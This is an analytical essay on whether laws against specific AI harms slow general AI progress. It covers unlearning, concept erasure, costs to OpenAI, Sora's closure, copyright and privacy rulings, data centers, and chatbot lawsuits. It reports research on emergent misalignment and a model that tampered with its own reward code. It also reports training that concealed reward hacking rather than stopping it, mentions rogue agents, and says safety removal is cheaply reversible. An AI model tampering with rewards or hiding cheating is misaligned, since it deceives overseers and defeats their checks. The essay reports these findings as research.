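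A developer can also comply by training a model so that knowledge of a forbidden subject collects in a known group of parameters, then deleting those parameters before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this produces two models, one with the ability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. A law that covers only what the public may use would let the developer keep the more capable one.

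### How long the removal lasts

Further training usually undoes unlearning and refusal training within a few hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the parameters. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted far longer, still lagging behind an unfiltered model after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the sort of text the filter had removed. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the biology knowledge either, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a strong unlearning method tested for comparison.

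The protection looks weaker when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker could reverse it for less than $100 in computing. In their experiment, the most expensive recovery cost $47 to $79 and restored the largest protein model's performance on viral sequences. O'Brien and colleagues think the bottleneck is data. Making the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and an attacker would need real weapons knowledge to assemble something worse. Their argument is fair for secret or scattered information but much weaker for anything an attacker can download in bulk.

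Rathi and Radford found that undoing their best filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing a filter on whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. Ordinary filtering therefore looks easier to undo than it does in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two studies used different models, subjects and attacks. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by periodically running the training in reverse on medical text during pretraining, so that the model got worse at predicting it. With a model of 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge then took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone.

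Filtered models can still use information they are given. When O'Brien's team gave them a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might, the models answered well. Circuit breaking made it harder for a model to use such a passage, but no defense the team tried held up against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. Agents that search the web are now common, so removing facts from a model's memory protects less than it once would have. A capable agent's ability to understand and combine what it finds is probably more dangerous than the facts it remembers, and filtering for one subject barely affects that ability.

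It is also unclear how much of this applies to the leading models, because most published experiments used models far smaller than those on the market. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had said precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Erasing concepts from pictures

*EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight image generator, was costly and significantly hurt the model. Many researchers have therefore turned to *concept erasure*, a form of unlearning for image models. The developer picks a concept, such as nudity, and adjusts a trained model so that a request for it produces something unrelated. A second training objective penalizes changes to how the model handles other concepts.

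Removal can work well against the chosen concept. *UnHype* (2026) describes a method that took about three hours of training. The researchers gave the altered Stable Diffusion model 4,703 prompts meant to elicit inappropriate images, and a nudity detector registered 8 hits, compared with 18 for a rival method.

Erasing a concept tends to damage a model's ability to draw similar things. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, found that most of them preserved image quality but that models struggled to draw a motorbike after losing "bicycle." The methods also made generation two to ten times slower, and prompts that only implied the erased concept could still produce it. *ActErase* (2026) reports tests in which erasing several concepts at once removed the human figure altogether. A deepfake law with a long list of forbidden subjects could therefore make an image model noticeably worse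 at drawing people, which would inconvenience illustrators but do nothing to limit cyberattacks.

Removing one ability without damaging others is even harder in video models. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan and colleagues say that one earlier method tended to remove the main subject along with the forbidden content, and another left videos nearly motionless. If video models become a route to more general abilities, a law that forced developers to use such crude tools could weaken those abilities too. Fan and colleagues' own method is meant to avoid these problems, and they report better results than earlier methods on both erasure and quality.

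Erasure often does not survive ordinary further training. People routinely train open-weight image models a little more to reproduce a drawing style or a particular face. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that this can weaken or even reverse the erasure, even when nobody intends it. Some components of the model barely change during such training, and they tend to drift back toward their original behavior. Erasure lasted better when the team left those components alone and changed others. Filtering the training data is not a reliable alternative. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) concludes that removing pictures of children from the data does not protect open-weight models from being used to generate such abuse material, and makes the models less general.

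### Narrow training that spreads

So far the evidence suggests that developers can remove one ability without losing the rest, but most of it concerns knowledge rather than propensities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text. Models whose developers filtered out toxic text have sometimes been easier to trick into bad behavior after safety training, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behavior to recognize it.

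Laws on AI companions mostly target propensities, such as flattering children or encouraging them to keep secrets. A developer cannot delete the documents from which a model learned to flatter, so it has to train the model to behave differently. Such training sometimes changes far more than the developer intended.

The best-known example is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that this happened in 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and in 6 percent of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.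 Since the code was identical, the models must have learned something from the apparent intention behind it.

Other researchers have since produced the effect in many models and with other kinds of data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent.

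One explanation is that a model represents what kind of character is speaking, and training it on bad advice about any subject shifts that character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model by locating a pattern of internal activity that existed before the harmful training. Blocking the pattern during that training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding it to the original model, without the harmful training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

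That is strong evidence about one model, but the general cause is still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the measured rate shifts substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that a single rate can mix up malice with a loss of competence. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the spread is broad but uneven across questions.

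Laws against specific harms could have wider benefits if good behavior spreads the same way, from how a model treats customers to how it treats its developer.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks it could cheat at, starting with flattering a user's political views and progressing to more serious cheating. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, the score that training pushes a model to increase. The model rewrote the code in its favor in 45 of 32,768 trials, though nobody had trained it to do that. A model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000 trials. When the researchers then trained the flattery away, tampering became less common but did not stop.

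The experiment on financial advice supports the same conclusion. Researchers pushed the misaligned model's internal activity toward honesty while it was answering, and misaligned answers fell from 40.7 percent to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the method. This only partly repaired the model's other behavior, even though its score on a test of honesty rose well above the original model's.

Fixing one of a model's bad habits can improve others, so a law that led a developer to train flattery or deception out of its main model, for all users, might make that model somewhat safer. But in the experiments that showed this, researchers were mostly repairing damage they had deliberately caused, and a commercial model's flattery may have little to do with whatever would make it resist its developer. The training would also change what the model tends to do, not what it can do, so anyone able to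 retrain the model could reverse the benefit. A company that took the cheapest route to compliance, such as filtering children's accounts, would get no such benefit because a filter doesn't change the model.

Training can also hide a behavior instead of ending it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. The pressure cut mentions of "hacking," or cheating on tasks to earn reward, by 61 percent, while signs of actual hacking rose by 26 percent.

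## Money, data and electricity

Companies can obey most laws against specific AI harms without making their models less capable. These laws could still slow progress in general capabilities if they took enough money from developers or restricted the data, chips and electricity used for training.

### What the laws cost

OpenAI is a useful test case because it sells to consumers on a huge scale and already spends far more than it earns. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company had annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November and expected to burn $45 billion in cash this year. Annualized revenue projects a short period's sales over twelve months, so it is less precise than an audited figure.

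The estimate below is deliberately harsh. It assumes that OpenAI owned and had to close every companion app in the world, lost every user under 18, and paid penalties every year. Companies don't publish their revenue from minors, so much of this is guesswork. The analytics firm Appfigures projected in 2025 that companion apps would take in about $120 million through the app stores that year. Character.AI has said that minors were less than a tenth of its users. Teenagers are also less likely to pay than adults or businesses, so 5 percent of OpenAI's revenue is a generous upper figure for the share that comes from minors.

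| Yearly cost | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companion apps close | $0.12 billion | $1 billion | Low: the app-store projection. High: about eight times that, to allow for websites and growth |
| OpenAI loses all users under 18 | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | 1 to 5 percent of revenue |
| Penalties | $0.02 billion | $1 billion | Low: roughly Italy's privacy fines against OpenAI and the maker of Replika. High: fifty times that |
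| Age checks, audits and staff | $0.05 billion | $0.2 billion | A guess |
| Total | $0.69 billion | $4.7 billion | |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | 1.4 percent | 9.4 percent | |

The high total is about what OpenAI loses in a month. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, put the company's operating loss at $13.5 billion for the last quarter. An unpopular model can cost more than all these laws together. According to Forlini, OpenAI's revenue was about 20 percent below internal expectations, partly because of the poor reception of GPT-6.2. That shortfall is about $12.5 billion a year, more than twice the high total.

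The cost would matter even less to larger companies. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors that they planned to spend a combined $490 billion to $520 billion that year on capital projects, much of it on chips and data centers. The high estimate of the cost is less than 1 percent of that.

The estimate leaves out damages for injured users, and a single extreme penalty could make it much too low. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, 7 percent of worldwide turnover, would cost OpenAI about $3.5 billion. A company that loses money also depends on investors, who care about future liabilities as well as current expenses. In December OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation, although Forlini's report links this to slowing growth, not to the law. If large penalties convinced investors that consumer AI was legally risky,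 the lost funding could far exceed the penalties. There is little sign of that yet. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, about a year after it agreed to one of the largest copyright settlements in history.

### Where Sora's chips went

If a company gives up a risky consumer product because of a harm law, it may move the freed chips and engineers to general models. The law could then speed up the work that worries people who fear catastrophe.

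OpenAI's closure of Sora, its video generator, shows how this can happen, although no harm law required it. The Sora app, launched in September 2025, reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the closing date for the version that other companies could build into their products. OpenAI also dropped video generation from its plans for ChatGPT, which Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) described as part of a shift toward business customers.

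The company gave computing as its reason, telling CNN that it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that the company did not have enough chips even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. Sora's models were also built very differently from the GPT series, and Brockman thought it was hard to sustain work on both.

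Outside reporting largely agrees and gives more detail on where the chips went. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, wrote that every chip making Sora clips was unavailable for business products and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while employees were under great pressure to catch up with Anthropic. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that before OpenAI announced the closure, it had moved Sora's processing capacity to a new general model, code-named Spud, which powers coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training another video model, but OpenAI rejected the idea as too expensive.

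Estimates of how much computing this freed vary widely. The Journal put Sora's losses at roughly $1 million a day, while *Why Sora failed*, by the investment research firm Sacra, put spending on video generation at $15 million a day. Sacra's figure looks too high for most of the time Sora was running. At its own estimate of $1.30 per ten-second clip, $15 million would pay for more than 11 million clips a day, but the app had only about a million daily users at its peak and normally allowed each about five free clips. Sacra also estimated that a clip took 40 minutes of chip time, which implies a price of about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, $1 million a day rents around 21,000 chips, enough for a large training run.

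Concern about harm played some part in Sora's decline. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) noted that the app had alarmed people in Hollywood and elsewhere. After criticism of celebrity deepfakes, OpenAI stopped users from making videos of celebrities without their consent, and MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says this reduced interest in the app. The Decoder lists copyright trouble and fear of damage to OpenAI's brand among the causes, but considers competition from Anthropic decisive. If a deepfake law had closed the app instead, OpenAI would still have been short of chips and had the same reasons to give them to its coding agents.

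TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* mentions reports that OpenAI paused an "erotic" version of ChatGPT around the same time, which may be a second case. That product would have raised questions about minors, but the pause also fits the company's decision to focus on fewer things.

The Sora research team stayed on to work on simulating the physical world for robotics rather than moving to general language models, though that work may also lead to more general abilities. Sora lost money, so closing it left OpenAI with more to spend. If a law closed a profitable product that used few chips, the company would have less to spend on training. A small company that makes AI companions might not train large models at all, but if it shut down while chips were scarce, another AI company would probably rent the ones it gave up.

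Outsiders usually learn about such transfers only through leaks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power. If they did so regularly, researchers could check whether they had moved chips to general models after a law against a specific harm took effect.

### Copyright

Copyright, privacy and planning laws mostly predate modern AI. Unlike a rule about what a chatbot may tell a child, they apply to things a developer needs before it has a product, so some people worried about catastrophe have tried to use them to restrict AI development. Remmelt Ellen, an organizer in the AI safety movement, has urged its funders to pay for lawsuits by artists and writers whose work developers copied without permission. Ellen would also support legal action over the treatment of data workers,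 unsafe uses of AI and pollution from computing. Ellen argues that these groups already have strong grievances but lack money, and that their cases could restrict development piece by piece, without waiting for a worldwide agreement.

Supporters of backing artists' lawsuits against AI companies compare it to environmentalists backing villagers who oppose a coal plant because it would spoil their view. The villagers' opposition could stop the plant even though they don't care about carbon emissions. Critics reply that the suits are slow, that the movement would lose sympathetic contacts inside the companies, and that a defeat could set a precedent that helps developers. They also point out that paying artists would satisfy many of them without making AI any safer. Ellen replies that artists want to be asked for consent, not just paid.

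The early rulings let courts test some of these predictions.

| Case | Court and date | Ruling | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Delaware federal court, February 2025 | Copying legal summaries to build a competing research tool was not fair use | Little, because Ross had already closed |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | California federal court, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not | A $1.5 billion settlement and destruction of the pirated files |
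| Kadrey v. Meta | California federal court, June 2025 | Training was fair use on the evidence the authors had presented | No change to training |
| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London, November 2025 | A trained image model was not itself an infringing copy | No change to the model |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich regional court, November 2025 | A model that had memorized song lyrics contained copies of them | An order concerning nine songs, open to appeal |

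Fair use is the exception in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup ruled that it covered training, and also buying printed books, cutting them up and scanning them. The company's liability came from the millions of books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not the models.

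A developer can therefore avoid Anthropic's mistake by buying a copy of each book, which costs far less than $3,000 and provides the same training text. The settlement also bears on the dispute between Ellen and the critics. The authors sued in August 2024 and settled about a year later, so the courts were quicker than skeptics expected. But the settlement gave the authors money, and Anthropic had released several stronger models in the meantime.

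Copyright law could still become much more expensive for AI developers. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for willful infringement. For the works in Anthropic's settlement, the maximum would have been $72 billion, enough to ruin the company at the time. Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, thought that training without permission would often be illegal because a flood of machine-written books could destroy the market for human ones. The writers suing Meta had barely argued this. If appeals courts adopted Chhabria's reasoning, developers might need licenses for most of what they train on. At $3,000 a work, five million books would cost $15 billion. The richest developers could pay that, but universities and small companies could not, so the rule might reduce the number of organizations with general capabilities without limiting the capabilities themselves.

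The Munich ruling goes further because it treats the model's parameters themselves as containing copies. But a developer could comply by licensing the songs or removing them from the training data, and nine sets of lyrics are unlikely to contribute much to a model's skill at programming. An order to destroy a whole model would remove its general capabilities too. American regulators have required companies to destroy algorithms built from improperly collected personal data, but none of the copyright cases above led to such an order against a leading language model.

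### Privacy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has gone further against chatbots than most privacy regulators. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because it saw no legal basis for using so much of it in training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after publishing more information about its use of data, giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

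The order restricted access for a month and may have removed a little data from later training. Some users got around the restriction. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools that hide a user's location. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about three hours of the company's current revenue, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

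In February 2023 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play from the app worldwide, and some users were distraught at the change in a companion they had grown attached to. The company later restored the feature for many existing customers. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. The 2023 order may have contributed to the removal, though the company gave other reasons. The removal affected what the chatbot would say, not how well the underlying model could reason.

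Privacy law has delayed access to training data in at least one important case. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after the Irish regulator objected. It began training in May 2025, after notifying users and giving them a way to object. The eleven-month delay was long for AI, but Meta could still train on other text, and it kept releasing models. A ban on training with any personal data would restrict developers far more, because ordinary web pages are full of it. European regulators have instead accepted that developers can sometimes use such data on the basis of their legitimate interests, if they take precautions.

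### Data centers

People object to data centers because of power bills, water use and noise, and these objections can directly limit how many chips a developer can run. A developer can filter a model's outputs, but filtering doesn't help if a data center can't get an electricity connection.

Most of the limits are local. Early in 2026 the city councils of Madison, Wisconsin, and New Orleans each adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on sites of more than 20 megawatts, which would have lasted until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

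The capacity that such limits affect is hard to estimate, because a moratorium also deters projects that nobody has announced, and developers often apply in several places to build one data center. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. A data center costs about $10 billion per gigawatt without chips and $50 billion with them, so that total could represent 2 to 10 gigawatts. Some of the delayed projects may still open.

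Ohio shows how misleading the totals can be. In July 2025 the state's regulator required new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserve, whether or not they use it. Requests for power then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped requests may have been for real projects that went to another state, but many were probably speculative, since a developer with firm plans would have expected to use most of its reservation anyway.

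Some blocked projects have moved. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data center called Project Blue in August 2025. Its developer continued with the site outside the city limits and replaced the planned water cooling with a system that uses much less water. In Wisconsin, Microsoft withdrew a proposal in the village of Caledonia in October 2025 after residents objected. Three months later, the neighboring village of Mount Pleasant, where Microsoft was already building, approved plans for fifteen more of its data centers. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any of them replaced the one in Caledonia, but Microsoft evidently still had places to build.

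Moving a project still takes time, and a developer that waits a year for power has fewer chips running that year. The effect would be large if many regions with spare electricity refused such projects at once. A few towns cannot do this on their own, but their refusal can help a neighbor with a struggling tax base attract the project.

### Chips, data and better algorithms

A shortage of data or electricity matters less if developers learn to do more with what they have. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the level at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

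Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might achieve 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours. Spread over 90 days, it would occupy 32,000 chips and draw roughly 45 megawatts, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including servers and cooling. Many existing data centers have more power capacity than that. The chips that Sora may have used could complete the same run in about four and a half months.

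backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's figure "really bad news" for international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figure describes most Claude models and not all of them, so the strongest may have needed considerably more. But if thresholds designed to catch frontier training miss many strong models, a local noise ordinance is unlikely to stop them.

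Training text has also become less of a constraint. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Many of these tasks are programming or mathematics problems that software can check, so the developer does not need more written text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's example of three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies measure prediction on different text and the tests used different settings.

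Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. By then Italy had already acted against ChatGPT, and some of the major copyright suits, including those against Meta and Stability AI, were under way. These legal actions did not visibly slow progress, though it might have been faster still without them.

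Kaplan warns that limiting pretraining alone would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can bring its own alignment problems. Kaplan was discussing voluntary limits among AI companies, but a copyright ruling that made text very expensive would create the same incentive.

Chips remain important no matter how efficient a single training run becomes. Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, estimated that AI accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration in the company's AI research over the past year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it was open to more than one interpretation.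 *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the true share is below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips to test their ideas, and those chips account for part of the acceleration. Tadepalli concludes that this favors regulating the computing used for research.

The benefit of new algorithms may depend on large amounts of computing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer short of chips would then lose some of the benefit of its best ideas as well as the ability to test them.

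Tadepalli's post uses a formula that can turn the cost of harm laws into time. The rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

If OpenAI lost 9.4 percent of its revenue, as in the high estimate, and cut research computing by the same proportion, progress would slow to 0.906^0.45, or about 96 percent of its former rate. A year's progress would take just over two weeks longer. In the low estimate, the delay would be about two days. If OpenAI instead took the whole $4.7 billion loss from an assumed research computing budget of $20 billion, the delay would be nearly seven weeks. The true delay could be longer because AI agents, which also run on chips, now do much of OpenAI's research work. But the company would have strong reason to cut almost anything else before research computing.

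## Courts, auditors and testing powers

A lawsuit that costs an AI company only a few hours' revenue can still matter for years, because later courts may follow the ruling. Laws against present harms can also create lasting institutions and powers, such as a profession of independent auditors or a legal right to test models. None of this makes a model less capable, but it could make dangerous models easier to control later if the rulings and institutions fit larger risks.

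### Negligence and defective design

American courts mostly handle injuries from chatbots under *tort law*, the rules on when one party must compensate another for harm. In a *negligence* claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the injury as a result. In a *strict product liability* claim, the plaintiff has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, regardless of how careful the company was. A design can be defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or because its dangers outweigh its benefits when a safer design was available.

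Suppose a chatbot encourages a depressed teenager to hide a suicide plan. To prove negligence, the family's lawyers would look for emails and test results showing that the company knew of the danger and released the chatbot anyway. To prove strict liability, they would try to show that the company could have built a version that ended such conversations. The company can address the strict liability claim by adding a filter, but to protect itself against negligence claims it may have to change how it decides what to release, which could affect every kind of risk.

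Strict liability covers only products, and courts disagree about whether software is one. In 2023 a Los Angeles judge ruled that social media platforms were not products for this purpose, but let young users' negligence claims go ahead. Courts also distinguish a product, such as a book, from the ideas in it. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had picked and eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, because it held that the book's advice was not a product.

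### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the two founders of Character.AI's maker. Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026) follows the case through the docket. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims and that the app was not a product. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), they compared talking to an AI character with talking to a character in a video game, and the Supreme Court treats video games as protected speech.

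Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether the law could provide a remedy, so the order did not establish that the chatbot caused the death.

Conway wrote that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech." She was only declining to decide the question so early in the case, though Courthouse News reported it as a finding that language models are not speech. She also accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The free-speech group FIRE criticizes her analysis as cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*.

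Conway also treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in it rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it. She pointed to the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. Conway's order was more definite, but it was one trial judge's view before anyone had presented evidence, and it does not bind other courts.

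Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for allegedly helping to develop the technology, as the Free Speech Center noted. Google said it was only an investor and service provider. Connecticut's companion law exempts many companies that supply models to others, so a tort claim might reach a developer that the statute exempts.

The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. On October 15, after court approvals, Garcia dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring the same claims again. Several other families' suits against the company also ended that month. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket. No court decided whether the chatbot's output was speech, whether its design caused the death, or whether Google bore any responsibility.

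Conway's distinction between defects and ideas would affect the two main routes to catastrophe differently. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus are much like the advice in the mushroom encyclopedia, so a victim would probably have to base a product claim on something else, such as the company's failure to check who was asking. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers is acting, not expressing an idea, so a court could more easily call its behavior a defect.

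A ruling on speech might hurt efforts to prevent catastrophe more than it helps them. If an appeals court held in a companion case that chatbot output has full constitutional protection, legislators would find it harder to restrict dangerous output too. They could still argue that preventing mass deaths justifies a restriction, but their legal position would be weaker than it is now.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

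Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the design claim relies on what an ordinary customer would expect of a safe product. The family also alleged that OpenAI cut safety testing short to launch its GPT-4o model ahead of Google. This allegation bears most on catastrophic risk, because rushed testing could miss any danger.

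OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 filing, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the cases arise from GPT-4o. They were still in progress on December 1, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described a family from Lebanon that had joined them. By Moen's count, no court had found a chatbot company liable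 for a death or injury as of October 25.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and offered its customers newer, more capable models. The lawsuits may have contributed to that decision, but withdrawing the model did not require OpenAI to give up any general capability.

#### Harm to other people

Some suits concern users who attacked other people, a kind of harm closer to catastrophic misuse. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims' families filed seven suits against OpenAI (Michigan Public, 2026). The families say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for gun violence planning and should have told the authorities. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's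 Crimes*.

A federal judge has let another such case, over a murder-suicide, proceed alongside a similar one in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that the ruling addressed the overlap between the two cases, not whether OpenAI is to blame.

Since 1976, California's courts have required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. If courts gave AI companies a similar duty, it could also cover a user whose questions about growing a pathogen had set off a filter. This would limit misuse without changing what the model can do. It might also give companies a reason to monitor less, since they would have to act on what they notice, so courts would need to penalize careless monitoring too.

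#### State attorneys general

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints emphasize harm to children but also raise "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes or act against their users' intentions. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns, and Texas sued in October, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reported.

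Iowa's suit is the clearest example so far of a legal campaign about present harms extending to a dangerous capability. But the states are relying largely on general consumer-protection statutes, which let their lawyers include claims about agents and children in the same complaint. A law limited to companion chatbots would not have allowed this. The suit therefore supports the case for broad laws against deception more than the case for narrow harm laws.

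A company facing the main accusation, that it exaggerated its products' safety, can respond by making them safer, but the easiest way to comply is to stop talking about safety. Frontier laws such as SB 53 make silence harder because they require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. A state could later use those plans as evidence that a developer broke a promise.

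### Wentworth's plan for winning precedents

In 2023, before any of these cases, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed using lawsuits over present harms to prepare for larger ones. An organization would find people harmed by AI, provide them with lawyers, and choose cases and courts likely to produce useful precedents. It might subsidize an existing law firm to do this. Wentworth's examples included a class action over chatbots' false statements, a suit by a celebrity or politician over deepfakes, and suits by companies whose staff had used a language model to fake reports.

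Wentworth wanted lawsuits to make companies take their safety procedures more seriously, but did not expect courts to make them insure against human extinction. Wentworth predicted that if a test raised an alarm, a leading developer would hold some meetings, train the model until the alarm stopped, and release it anyway. A company that had already lost expensive lawsuits after doing this might hold the model back.

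Critics objected that some of these claims would be unreasonable even if AI never became more powerful. Courts don't make Adobe pay when a teenager forges a driver's license with Photoshop, and if they did, graphics software would probably get worse. A carmaker pays when a badly made battery catches fire, but not when a drunk driver crashes.

Wentworth replied that liability would not ban AI products. If they do far more good than harm, their makers can compensate the injured and still make money, as employers do when they pay for workplace injuries. The critics answered that a company collects only part of the value its product creates, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withdraw a worthwhile product.

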